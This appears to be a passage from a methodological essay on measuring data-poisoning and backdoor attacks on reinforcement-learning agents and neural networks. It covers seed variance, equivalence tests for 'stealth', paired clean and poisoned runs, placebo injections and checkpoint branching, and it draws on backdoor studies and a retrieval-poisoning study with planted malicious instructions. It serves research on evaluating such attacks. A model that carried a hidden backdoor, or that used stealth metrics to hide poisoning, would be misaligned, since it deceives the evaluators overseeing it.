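A small SD can also be misleading. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety limits, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. The SD of 2.1 for unpoisoned Intersection agents might mean that agents learn the task reliably, or that the five runs had similar scores by chance.

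### Episodes are not new agents

Rathbun and colleagues write that they computed averages and SDs over "100 trajectories and 5 training seeds", where a trajectory is the record of one episode. This could mean the SD of the five agents' averages or the SD of all the episodes pooled. The intervals above assume the first. If the second is right, the intervals are probably too wide, because pooled episodes also vary within each agent. The published figures would then not be enough to calculate the correct width.

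One result supports the first reading. In the ball-carrying task, SleeperNets-C had an average ASR of 74.5% with an SD of 49.4 points. With that average, the SD cannot exceed 44 points for 100 percentages or 43 for five. Four agents could produce these figures if three had ASRs of about 99% and one had an ASR near zero. Unless the SD is a misprint, it seems to measure variation across agents, although apparently only four of them.

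Episodes from one agent, like successive rounds of one federated run, are not independent repetitions of training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise treats test prompts as repeated measurements of one trained model. Suppose an evaluator had 100 Pacman episodes from each agent, with the published SDs, and treated all 500 per group as independent. The standard error would shrink from 130 to 13, and the interval for the difference would run from about −62 to −11. This would look like clear evidence of harm, even though the result is almost uninformative about the attack.

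Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much of the variation comes from each source. He trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each to find a ball in small mazes, then tested every trained agent three more times on the same mazes. The variance of an average success rate on a fixed set of mazes is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r)

for n_s seeds, n_m mazes and n_r tests per maze. The first term is the variation between trained agents. The second reflects that different agents find different mazes hard, and the third is the randomness of single episodes. Testing more often reduces only the last term. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points between the two kinds of agent, an evaluator would need 43 seeds with one test per maze, and still 36 with three.

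Turning the success rate into a yes-or-no result makes the noise much worse. Reveron-Fonseca also used a fixed rule to classify whether each agent had "acquired" the task. When he retested the same saved agents, the classification changed for 8 of the 30 agents that had a memory. Detecting a 10-point gap took 11 seeds with the success rate and 93 with the yes-or-no result.

### One baseline for many comparisons

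Rathbun and colleagues also reduce the results of one test to a pass-or-fail judgment. They trained Daze agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 combinations of attack settings. They write that all but one combination gave an average return within one SD of the unpoisoned average, which was 2,085.4 with an SD of 287.0. This is true only if gains are ignored, because five combinations were more than one SD above the unpoisoned average, the highest at 2,706.4.

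This criterion is easier to meet when the baseline is noisier. In Pacman, where the unpoisoned SD is 236.5, an attack could remove over a third of the return and still meet it. In Breakout, where the unpoisoned SD is only 9.4, Daze fails with a loss of 2%, because its average was 10.9 points below the unpoisoned average. The 95% interval for that difference, however, runs from about −49 to +27.

The 16 combinations also share one baseline, so any error in it affects all 16 comparisons. The standard error of the Hopper baseline is 287/√5, or 128 points. If the five unpoisoned agents happened to do badly, every attack would look less harmful than it is. Eleven of the 16 poisoned averages were above the baseline, which a low baseline could explain. The same may have happened in Frogger, where three of the four attacks seemed to improve the agents. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Daze's good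 returns in the games may come from making agents more robust, but SleeperNets, which works differently, averaged 476.6 in Frogger, only three points below Daze.

The paper also happens to show how much an average of five agents can change when someone repeats the experiment. Daze's main Hopper result and one of the 16 combinations have the same attack settings, but the average return was 2,321.5 in the first and 1,926.3 in the second. The first is 11% above the unpoisoned average and the second is 8% below it, so the poison appears to raise the return in one table and lower it in the other.

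A clerical error in a shared baseline spreads in the same way. The paper reports an unpoisoned Hopper return of 2,085.4 (SD 287.0) for a second training algorithm, TD3, and exactly the same figures for PPO. The two algorithms are unlikely to match to the last digit, especially as TD3's unpoisoned return on Half Cheetah was 14,352, eight times PPO's. If the figures were correct, poison would have raised the TD3 agents' return on Hopper by 58%, with an interval far from zero. Someone probably copied the wrong row, so the effect of the poison on TD3 agents in Hopper is unknown.

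An evaluator who compares many attacks with one baseline should train more clean runs than runs of each attack. If all groups have the same SD, the most efficient number of clean runs is √k times the number of runs per attack, where k is the number of attacks or settings. With 16 settings and five runs of each, that is 20 clean runs. Going from five clean runs to 20 would add 18% to the 85 runs already trained and cut the standard error of each comparison by a fifth.

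### Showing that a difference is small

An interval that includes zero does not show that an attack leaves normal performance intact. With two agents per group, the interval would include zero for almost any attack. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how Henderson and colleagues drew attention to seed variance in reinforcement learning in 2018. Researchers have usually responded by running more seeds to detect differences, but a claim of stealth needs evidence that the difference is small.

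An equivalence test supplies that evidence. Before the experiment, the evaluator fixes a margin δ, the smallest change in return that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the poison changes the average return by at least δ, so the evaluator needs evidence against a change that large. Knopov and Shvai (2026) adapt the method to repeated training runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. The method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of at least δ and one against a gain of at least δ. If both tests reject, the evaluator can call the groups equivalent within the margin.

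The result is the same as checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its side. The average return can't be both too low and too high, so at most one of the two errors is possible. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that no further correction is needed.

For Daze on Half Cheetah, where Rathbun and colleagues report no drop, the 90% interval runs from about −223 to +6. With a margin of 10% of the unpoisoned return, or 174 points, the test fails because a loss of more than 174 points remains plausible. With a margin of 15%, or 260 points, it passes. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore get either answer. Fixing the margin in points, perhaps from earlier runs, is also safer than setting it as a percentage of a baseline the experiment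 has yet to measure.

If the evaluator cares only about harm to the agent, the test for a loss is enough. Claiming that nobody could tell poisoned agents from clean ones also requires a test for a gain, since an unexplained 26% gain in Frogger might also attract attention.

The price of a narrow margin is the number of runs. For an 80% chance of passing when the poison truly does nothing, Knopov and Shvai's formula requires about

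n ≈ 17 × (s/δ)²

runs per group, where s is the SD between runs. With a 10% margin, Half Cheetah would need about seven runs per group after a correction for small samples. Pacman would need over 180, because its SDs average about a third of the return. Detecting a true 10% loss in Pacman would take nearly as many. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, calculates that showing a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 99 seeds per group when the SD between seeds is 5 points.

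Knopov and Shvai began with an experiment that was much too small. Two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, scored 0.0056 apart on a 0-to-1 scale. That was inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test still failed (p = 0.33). With that much variation between runs, two identical methods would have passed only about 3% of the time, and an 80% chance of passing would have required 12 runs per method. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, it would have required about 42.

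They also tried to choose the number of runs from a pilot, using 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in seed. A pilot with five runs per group usually underestimated the variation, so the main experiment passed 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Replacing the pilot's variance with a cautious upper estimate raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

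Even a well-planned test can miss rare failures. Suppose a poison makes one agent in ten fail completely and doesn't affect the others, so the average return falls by 10%. A sample of five poisoned agents would include no failures 59% of the time, and their returns would look normal. Knopov and Shvai warn that an equivalence test can then pass far more often than its 5% error rate allows. They advise treating the frequency of failure as a separate quantity. The evaluator would need 29 poisoned agents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

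### Why an absolute difference is never zero

Rathbun and colleagues also define stealth formally. The attacker wants to minimise the expected absolute difference between a poisoned and an unpoisoned agent:

E|V_P(s) − V_C(s)|

where V is the return that an agent can expect from state s onwards, and the average covers all states and both agents' training runs. The definition suits their proofs, which concern agents that have learned the task perfectly. All such agents have the same expected return, so the difference can be zero.

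Agents trained in practice differ from one another without any poison. Suppose that the poison does nothing, so that V_P and V_C are two independent results from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their difference has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ√2. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

E|V_P − V_C| = √(2/π) × σ√2 = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

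If the measure used the return of whole episodes in place of V, a harmless poison would score about 267 points in Pacman, or 42% of the unpoisoned return, and 2.4 points in Intersection. The same poison would appear about a hundred times less stealthy in Pacman only because the returns of unpoisoned agents vary more there.

An attack can score better than no attack. Daze's agents varied less in Pacman than the unpoisoned ones, and the measure comes to about 234 when calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. A poison that slightly lowered every agent's return but made training more consistent could therefore appear stealthier than one with no effect.

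Taking the absolute difference between group averages reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. With five agents per group and a harmless poison, the expected difference is 1.13σ/√5, or about half a standard deviation. For Pacman, that is 119 points, about three times the observed gap of 37. An evaluator who averaged such gaps over many tasks would find a loss of stealth even if every poison were harmless. The absolute difference in attack success rates, which Shen and colleagues proposed for text classifiers, has the same bias.

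The simplest solution is to keep the sign, report the difference with its interval and test it against a margin. Evaluators who also want to detect changes in spread can compare unpoisoned agents with each other and subtract that variation:

2E|V_P − V_C| − E|V_P − V_P′| − E|V_C − V_C′|

where V_P′ and V_C′ come from second, independently trained agents of each kind. This quantity, known as the energy distance, is zero when the poison doesn't change the distribution of returns and positive otherwise. For Daze in Pacman, a normal approximation gives about 10 points instead of 234. Five agents per group are too few to measure it precisely, but they already provide ten pairs of unpoisoned agents, so a first estimate needs no further training.

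## A clean twin: sharing the seed between clean and poisoned runs

In Rathbun and colleagues' Pacman experiment, returns varied so much between agents that five clean and five poisoned runs left the poison's effect almost unknown. Training more agents would reduce the uncertainty, but an evaluator can sometimes get the same benefit without extra runs by giving each poisoned run a clean twin with the same seed. If a seed produces good agents with or without the poison, both scores are high, and subtracting one from the other cancels the seed's shared effect.

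### The variance of a paired difference

Let P be the score of a poisoned run and C the score of the clean run with the same seed. For each seed, the distance of P − C from its average is P's distance from its own average minus C's. Squaring this and averaging over seeds gives

Var(P − C) = Var(P) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(P, C)

The covariance is positive when seeds that do well in clean training also tend to do well in poisoned training. With unrelated seeds it is zero, and the two variances simply add up. If both groups have the same standard deviation σ and the correlation between twins is ρ, the standard error of the average difference over n pairs is

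SE = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the correlation between paired runs is 0.9, and the evaluator trains five pairs. The standard error of the mean difference is 2√(0.2/5), or 0.40 points. With unrelated seeds it would be 2√(2/5), or 1.26 points, and reducing it to 0.40 would take 50 runs per group instead of five.

Pairing shrinks the confidence interval slightly less than it shrinks the standard error. Five pairs give only five differences to estimate the spread from, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.31 for two unrelated groups of five. With five pairs, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3. In the example, the interval is ±1.1 points with pairing and ±2.9 without.

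*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested the method on a simulated economy in which 100 households and a government learn how to behave. For each of three government objectives, Sharma ran each of 22 seeds twice, once with a government that could also pay every household a basic income and once with a government that could not. The table shows how strongly the twins' results correlated.

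| Government's objective | Correlation in output per person | Correlation in wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Output and equality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Equality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

With the combined objective, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039 on average. (The index is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one household owns everything.) The paired 95% interval for the change runs from −0.052 to −0.027, so inequality clearly fell. Without pairing, the interval runs from −0.097 to 0.018 and includes zero. An interval as narrow as the paired one would have taken over 900 runs with unrelated seeds, instead of 44. With the output objective, where the correlation was 0.681, pairing narrowed the interval by only about 40%, and the interval still included zero.

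Both intervals for each objective come from the same 44 runs, but Sharma calculated the wider one by ignoring which runs shared a seed. When researchers share seeds but publish only an average and a standard deviation for each group, readers have to ignore the pairing too, because they can't calculate the covariance from those figures. Publishing the difference for each seed avoids this.

Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within it. For the combined objective, the typical difference in output between twins was about 6% of the variation between seeds. A poison that slightly changes how well a system works might behave similarly, but one that makes some runs fail completely would not, because a failed run has little in common with its twin.

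Pairing also helps less when one group varies much more than the other. In Rathbun and colleagues' Intersection task, the standard deviation of the return was 2.1 for unpoisoned agents and 137.7 for agents poisoned with SleeperNets-C. Even a perfect correlation between twins would have reduced the variance of the difference by only 3%, because the clean runs varied so little.

### How much correlation to expect

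Two other studies that shared seeds had much lower correlations than Sharma's. Reveron-Fonseca trained his agents with and without a memory on the same 30 seeds. The agents with a memory succeeded 25.1 percentage points more often, and the standard deviations between seeds were 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the twins' results were uncorrelated, the 95% interval would be about ±4.3 points. The published paired interval is just as wide, so the correlation must have been close to zero.

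When he repeated six of the runs with the same seeds, the final weights matched the earlier ones bit for bit. But the two kinds of agent had different networks, so the same seed could not give them the same initial weights. A clean and a poisoned run can start from identical weights, which should help.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents with several kinds of reward, using the same eight seeds for each. His published scores for each seed give a correlation of 0.53 between teams with one shared reward and teams whose agents got feedback from a learned estimate of their contribution. The correlation was −0.41 between the shared reward and a reward for the burning that each agent prevented, and pairing by seed increased the variance of that difference by 14%. Eight seeds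 are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

The correlation matters for planning an experiment, but an evaluator doesn't need to know it to analyse a finished one, because the standard deviation of the paired differences already reflects it. If five pairs show a correlation of 0.9, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99, so an evaluator can't use such a small pilot to predict how many runs pairing will save.

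### One skipped draw shifts all the later ones

A program's "random" numbers come from a fixed list determined by the seed, and the program takes them in order. Two runs with the same seed have the same list, but they may use the same number for different purposes. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in disease simulations. "Common random numbers" is the statistical term for giving two simulations the same random inputs so that chance affects both alike.

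Their example has two people who can't infect each other. The program draws a number to decide whether person 1 gets infected and, if so, draws another for the incubation time. It then does the same for person 2. In the invented figures below, each person has a 50% risk of infection, and a vaccine halves person 1's risk to 25%. A person is infected if the number drawn is below their risk.

| Next number on the list | Run without the vaccine | Run with the vaccine |
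|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person 1 gets infected | Person 1 stays healthy |
| 0.70 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 stays healthy |
| 0.30 | Person 2 gets infected | Not needed |

The vaccine appears to prevent two infections, although only person 1 received it. Because person 1 stayed healthy, the program skipped the incubation draw, and person 2 got the number 0.70 instead of 0.30. If those two numbers were swapped, the vaccine would appear to have infected person 2. In a larger simulation, one skipped draw would shift the numbers for every later person.

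These errors do not bias the average over many seeds, since each run on its own is still a valid simulation. But they weaken the correlation between twins, and that correlation is the reason for sharing a seed. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the covariance can even become negative, in which case shared seeds give a less precise estimate than unrelated ones.

Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a name for the event:

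U = g(seed, event)

where g is a function that turns the two into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random. Person 2's infection always gets the number for "infection, person 2", whether or not the program ever asks for "incubation, person 1". An older and weaker remedy is to keep a separate list for each kind of event. A skipped incubation draw then can't affect infections, but it still shifts every later incubation time.

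If a simulation tests each person for infection every day, the name of each random draw has to include the day, or each person would get the same draw every day. The name also can't include anything the treatment changes, such as the number of cases so far, because all the draws would change once the vaccine prevented one case. The extra computation is usually modest. Of two suitable generators, one takes about twice as long as a standard generator and the other is about 5% faster, not counting the time needed to build complicated names.

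### Added records and the order of training

Buffalo and colleagues write about simulations of people, but it follows from their argument that a poisoned record could shift the random draws in training in the same way. Suppose a program shuffles its training data by giving each record the next random number and sorting by those numbers. If the attacker's record is at the top of the file, every clean record gets a different number, and the whole order changes. If it is at the bottom, the clean records keep their relative order in the first epoch, but the program has used one extra number, so the second epoch's order is different.

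Federated learning has a similar weak point. If the simulated attackers use numbers from the server's list to choose which images to poison, then from the next round onwards the server will pick different clients than in the clean run. The difference between the two runs then includes the effect of training on different clients' data. Separate lists for the attackers and the server would prevent this. With named draws, the server could calculate a number for each client from the seed, the round and the client's identifier, and pick the ten clients with the lowest numbers.

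Named draws keep the clean records in the same relative order, but an added record still pushes the ones behind it back by one place, so some of them move to a later batch. Replacing a clean record with a poisoned one avoids this but loses clean data. The evaluator then has to decide whether the old record's random choices, such as how its image is cropped, belong to the record or to its place in the batch. The poisoned image gets the crop that the clean one would have had only if the crop belongs to the place in the batch. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the same choice for a patient who sees a different nurse in each simulation, and conclude that no program can make it automatically.

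In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a billion parameters to a clean twin. They studied whether one can tell that a model has trained on a particular document, but the design would also suit a study of poisoning. The Allen Institute for AI had published its OLMo 2 model from before the last 50 billion tokens of training, the finished model, and the seed that fixed the data order. Banaei and colleagues repeated this last stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 24,081 of about 12 million chunks of text with their own documents. They checked the inserted chunks against a list made in advance and audited the order afterwards. The institute's finished model served as the clean twin, so they had to run this stage only once.

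The shared data order mattered little for their question. They used the clean twin as a reference for recognising documents from the training data, then tried another model from the institute that had seen the same data in a different order. The second reference kept 92% of the first one's advantage over guessing. To detect that a model had trained on a collection of documents, they needed 13 pairs of documents with the exact twin and 14 with the other model. Each pair was an inserted document and a similar one they had left out, so differences that affected both documents equally cancelled within the pair. A study of an attack's effect on overall accuracy has no comparison within pairs, so it may depend more on the shared order.

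### Small differences that grow

Twins can diverge even when their random draws match exactly, because the poison changes the weights and training can amplify the change. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes two image classifiers trained with the same seed, except that one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 epochs, the two disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for classifiers with entirely different seeds. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent made performance vary about as much as any other source of randomness did.

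For an image classifier trained this long, a shared seed may therefore bring almost no benefit. In the example with five pairs, the standard error could be close to 1.26 points rather than 0.40. A shared seed is more promising for short training, where the classifiers with the altered weight disagreed much less than unrelated ones.

### Placebo injection

A poisoned run contains records that its clean twin doesn't, and those records teach something harmful. A third run with the same seed can separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of changing the records at all. The evaluator replaces the poisoned records with the same number of harmless ones, in the same positions, and trains as before. The other records then stay in the same batches as in the poisoned run. The harmless records should also match the poisoned ones in length and format, so that the program makes the same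 number of random draws when processing them.

Suppose the evaluator repeats all three runs with enough seeds to measure average accuracy to within a few tenths of a point. The results could look like any of these invented cases.

| Clean | Placebo | Poisoned | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | The poison's content did the harm |
| 90.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | Inserting any such records does the same harm |
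| 90.0% | 88.5% | 87.0% | Insertion and content each cost 1.5 points |
| 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Neither had a measurable effect on accuracy |

The last row does not rule out a backdoor. To look for one, the evaluator compares how often the placebo and poisoned models give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. The placebo records should not contain the trigger, because pairing it with correct answers could teach the placebo model to ignore it, making that model less sensitive to the trigger than a clean one.

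The placebo runs also show how much twins differ without any poison. If individual placebo runs score as much as 2 points above or below their clean twins in accuracy, a single poisoned run that scores 1.5 points below its twin is no evidence of harm, even with a shared seed.

The results of Banaei and colleagues illustrate why the placebo should resemble the poison. On scientific papers from arXiv that neither model had trained on, their model's average log-probability per token was 0.0421 higher than its clean twin's. Having trained on a particular paper added only another 0.0232 on that paper. Without similar papers for comparison, most of the difference between the twins on an inserted paper would have been mistaken for memory of that paper, when it came from general practice with the genre. Poison written as medical advice would likewise need a placebo of harmless medical advice.

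A placebo usually has some effect of its own, and the choice of placebo can reverse the apparent effect of the attack. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted documents in a collection from which a search system picks material for a language model. They did not train a model, but their controls are relevant here. Each planted document repeated a user's question, and some versions added a malicious instruction. As a placebo, they added ordinary text of the same length from the collection. The table shows ranking quality on the NFCorpus collection for one search method, which compares documents by their general topic. Higher scores are better.

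| Planted documents | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.221 |
| Question only | 0.086 |
| Question and malicious instruction | 0.131 |
| Question and ordinary text | 0.168 |

The malicious instruction raised ranking quality by 0.045 compared with the question alone, but lowered it by 0.037 compared with ordinary text. The results differ in direction because adding almost any text makes the planted document a weaker match for the question, and the instruction weakened the match less than ordinary text did. With a search method that counts matching words, the instruction and the ordinary text had practically the same effect.

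Harmless records can also change the poison's effect if both are in the same run. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, a classifier of handwritten digits was trained on 500 poisoned images, in which digits from 0 to 4 had a white patch and the label 7. It then classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, apparently because the classifier learned from the contrast that the patch determined the label. A placebo therefore belongs in a separate run. In the coin-flip design, the harmless records that replace excluded insertions could strengthen the included ones.

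### Identical results do not prove alignment

Buffalo and colleagues call a vaccine that does nothing a "placebo". If a simulation with a placebo gives different results from one without it, the extra random draws must have shifted the others. But Buffalo and colleagues point out that identical results do not prove that the draws are aligned.

The two-person example shows why. If the vaccine's effectiveness is zero, person 1's risk stays at 50%. Person 1 gets infected in both runs, the program draws an incubation time in both, and person 2 gets the same number, so the results match exactly. The fault appears only when the vaccine works, because the program then skips a draw. Similarly, a placebo record may pass through a training program exactly as a clean one does, while the poisoned record sets off a filter or makes a simulated agent end an episode early.

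Misaligned runs can also have the same accuracy, since two classifiers can both get 1,841 of 2,000 test images right but make different mistakes. Comparing the order of the records, the clients chosen in each round and the final weights is a much stricter check than comparing accuracy.

A difference between the placebo run and the clean run doesn't prove that the random draws are misaligned, because training on a harmless record also changes the weights. The evaluator can test the draws separately by multiplying the loss on the inserted records by zero, so that the model learns nothing from them. A run with the placebo and a run with the poison should then end with the same weights. If they don't, some draws have probably shifted. This inference requires that repeated runs on the same hardware give identical weights and that the network doesn't use averages over the whole batch, through which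 even an ignored record could affect the others. The test covers only the insertion itself, since a poison that the model never learns can't change what happens later.

### Branching from a saved state

If the poison enters late in training, the twins can share all the training up to that point. The evaluator saves the state of the run just before the injection and continues it twice, once with clean data and once with the poison. The saved state must include the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. In reinforcement learning, it must also include the state of the simulated world.

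Branching saves computation as well. If the poison enters after 80% of training, five pairs take as much computation as six full runs instead of ten. Both branches of a pair start from the same partly trained model, so random variation in the first 80% can't cause a difference between them.

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator was built for this kind of comparison. It can save any moment of a fire, including the agents' positions, their water supplies and the state of its random number generators, and replay it with different actions. In one test, he took 32 saved moments and replayed a single step with and without each agent's firefighting. With shared random draws, the fire spread in the same way in both replays except where the agent had acted. The variance of the estimated effect was 934 times larger with separate draws than with shared ones. If both replays vary equally, this ratio implies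 a correlation of about 0.999 between their outcomes when they share draws. Under the simulator's rules, firefighting can never increase the burning, yet 46.9% of the estimates with separate draws had the wrong sign, compared with none of those with shared draws.

Replays that continued to the end of the fire were far less precise. Moghaddasi took one agent at a time, tried each of its 20 possible actions, and replayed each action with the same 16 sets of random draws. The estimated effects were about as large as their noise. For one of the trained models, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions reliably. One action among hundreds may have little effect on a whole fire. Another likely reason is that the correlation between branches fades. Once the fires differ, the agents see different things and make different choices, so the same random number applies to a different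 situation in each branch.

Two copies of a neural network drift apart less if they split later in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied image classifiers during training, changed one copy's weights, and then trained both with the same data order and other random choices. To measure how far the copies had separated, they mixed the two sets of final weights in different proportions and recorded how much the loss rose. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the loss rise considerably. The same small changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. From the halfway point, only very large changes, equal to 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

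This is encouraging for evaluators who study late poisoning, but poison, unlike a single random change, pushes the weights in a chosen direction, often over many batches. Kwok and colleagues found that late in training the direction of a change influences how far the copies separate. If the poison is present from the start, the evaluator can't branch the runs at a later point and has only the shared seed.

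In a fine-tuning attack, the pretrained model is a natural starting point for both the clean and poisoned runs. Kwok and colleagues found in their experiments that fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, copies of a BERT model diverged most when they started from the version with the most pretraining.

An evaluator can track how the branches diverge by testing both at the same steps. Banaei and colleagues saved 24 pairs of matching checkpoints. Documents they inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run, so the measured effect also depends on how long after the branch the test happens. The team then gave both models the same later training as the institute's chat model, with identical data, order and seeds, and 89% of the average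 effect remained.

Pairs that all continue from one saved state show only what the poison does to that one model at that moment, as with repeated unlearning runs on one classifier. The choice of moment also matters. In Moghaddasi's main test of the trained models, seven of the eight saved moments fell in the second half of the longest possible episode, and he also tested moments from earlier in the fires. An evaluator who has enough computation for six pairs and wants to know how the attack works in general should take one pair from each of six runs with different seeds, even though training to six branch points takes longer than training to one.
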